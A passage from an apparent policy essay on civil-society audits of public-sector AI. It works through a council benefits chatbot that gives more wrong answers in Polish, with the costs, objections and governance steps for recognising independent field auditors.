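The chatbot gets 20 of 200 answers wrong in English (10%) and 40 of 200 in Polish (20%). The charity could have found that without any new rights. The logs show that in 27 of the 40 Polish failures, the search tool had opened an old page of rates that the council had updated only in English. The council also supplies monthly totals, but not the conversations. About 250 tenants in arrears use the chatbot in Polish each month, so roughly 50 may be getting a wrong answer if their questions resemble those in the test.

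Before replying, the ombudsman has another benefits adviser rescore 80 of the saved answers. In the reply, the ombudsman accepts both failure rates and tells the council to correct the page within 14 days and contact tenants who may have lost money. The ombudsman rejects the charity's request to switch off the Polish service, because four answers in five are right and many tenants use it when the office is closed. If the charity disagrees, it can respond to that reasoning. A month later, the charity repeats the test with questions it had kept secret.

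| Work | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Charity: sorting complaints | Two people, 45 minutes each per complaint, or 12 days at £180 | £2,160 |
| Charity: test, report and retest | The £6,000 budget given earlier | £6,000 |
| Charity: analysing the records | A programmer for five days at £300 | £1,500 |
| Charity: registration and secure storage | A share of the yearly cost | £500 |
| Council and software firm: records and reply | Eight days at £250 | £2,000 |
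| Ombudsman: handling the case | Twelve days at £250 | £3,000 |
| Ombudsman: rescoring 80 answers | One day at £200 | £200 |
| Total | | £15,360 |

The total leaves out office rent, volunteers' time and any lawsuit. At about $1.30 to the pound, METR's $400,000 of computing credits would pay for about twenty cases like this one. The two kinds of investigation answer different questions, but the difference in cost is a reason to give field audits their own budget. Otherwise, one large investigation could use up the whole fund.

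### Objections to formal recognition

Formal status may make groups less critical. A charity that will need the council's logs next year, for example, has a reason to soften its criticism now. The board can reduce this risk by judging only a group's methods when deciding whether to renew its status, and by giving neither the regulator nor the company a veto over publication. Because some risk will remain, groups without status should keep the right to an answer.

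A scheme may also shut out small groups, even where lawmakers wanted it to be wide. The consumer group Which? (2025) told Ofcom that it had interpreted the super-complaint rules too restrictively in its draft guidance, which would make it "very challenging" for organisations with robust evidence of harm to complain. California's law exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its reporting and independence rules, but this exemption wouldn't help a tenants' charity. Free registration would help small groups, as would letting them file jointly with a larger group.

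Campaign groups are often partisan and unelected, as companies complain. But under the second arrangement the charity makes no decisions. It supplies evidence, which the ombudsman weighs against the council's reply. A partisan auditor who saves the system's answers and publishes the method is also easier to check than a neutral one who does neither. The board should remove any group that invents results or hides its funding, and publish its reasons.

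Leaks are most worrying for the personal data in tenants' conversations. The council should therefore supply totals where they are enough, as in the example, and let a vetted person read conversations only on its premises. Trade secrets are easier to handle, because few field audits need a model's weights. If the software firm considers its instructions secret, the auditor can read them under supervision and describe only the faulty instruction.

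A regulator could receive more reports than it can handle, especially now that a chatbot can write a plausible complaint in seconds. Britain allows each eligible group one online safety super-complaint every six months, though a group may withdraw a complaint and replace it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Government details Online Safety Act super-complaints mechanism to tackle systemic failings* (2025). This limit is crude because two urgent faults can appear in the same month. It would be better to require the saved answers and scoring rules with every report, and to let the regulator answer several reports about the same fault together. At twelve working days each, fifty cases a year would need about three staff.

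A formal audit may also make a bad system look trustworthy. An early version of SB 813 would have given legal immunity for harm caused by AI that a designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The final law dropped the immunity and instead makes an audit relevant in court but not decisive. This could still favour companies, because a firm can show a jury a clean report from an auditor it chose and paid. Field auditors should issue dated findings about named tasks and never a certificate. They should also report faults that the company repaired during the audit, as Manheim and colleagues recommend, because an unreported repair hides how easily the system failed.

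The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both California laws for a different reason. According to Xinhua, it argued that a state regime would add to fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing. This is a fair concern about technical standards for models, but it matters much less for a test of whether a chatbot states local benefit rules correctly, because those rules already differ from place to place.

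### Where regulators are weak

A duty to answer audit findings achieves little if the regulator has very few staff or reports to the minister who bought the system. In that case, the law can send findings to a stronger body, such as the national audit office, an ombudsman or a parliamentary committee. Auditors should publish first and not depend on an official reply. Where the government harasses its critics, it could use a compulsory register to target auditors, so a university or a regional board abroad should recognise auditors and store copies of the evidence.

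Money and access are scarcer in such places too. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research that found people from the Global South consistently under-represented among those who evaluate AI's social impact. A regional fund could pay for auditors in several countries and let them share lawyers and programmers. Audit clauses in development banks' contracts would be especially useful here, because a government that ignores its own regulator may still comply with a bank to get its next payment. ICAAD, a non-profit, draws on the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance to argue for properly funding the civil-society groups that document governments' algorithmic scandals. Nearly 170 countries attended the meeting in July 2026, but it ended without a negotiated text, so nobody there committed any money.

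### What can start without new law

Only legislation can make an unwilling company open its records or stop it from suing. But a public body that buys AI can set terms in the contract. The council could require the software firm to keep logs, allow outside tests and answer findings within 20 days. A standard clause would save other councils from drafting their own.

A regulator can also promise to answer audits by a set date and publish how often it does so. According to Stanford HAI, Raji argued in 2021 that the US Federal Trade Commission already had legal access to companies' information, an incident database and a way of vetting outside auditors. The commission could share some of that access with qualified groups if its leaders wanted to. Foundations can set up a small fund and hire people to rescore the audits it pays for. Auditors can agree on a common report format and set up a public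 register, which a future oversight board could adopt after they had been tested in use.

California is about to start work on official standards and has until January 2028 to publish its criteria for verification organisations. Tenants' groups and unions can ask now for seats in the working groups. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If she is right, rules written for hired auditors could be in place before anyone has asked how they affect civil-society groups that audit without pay.
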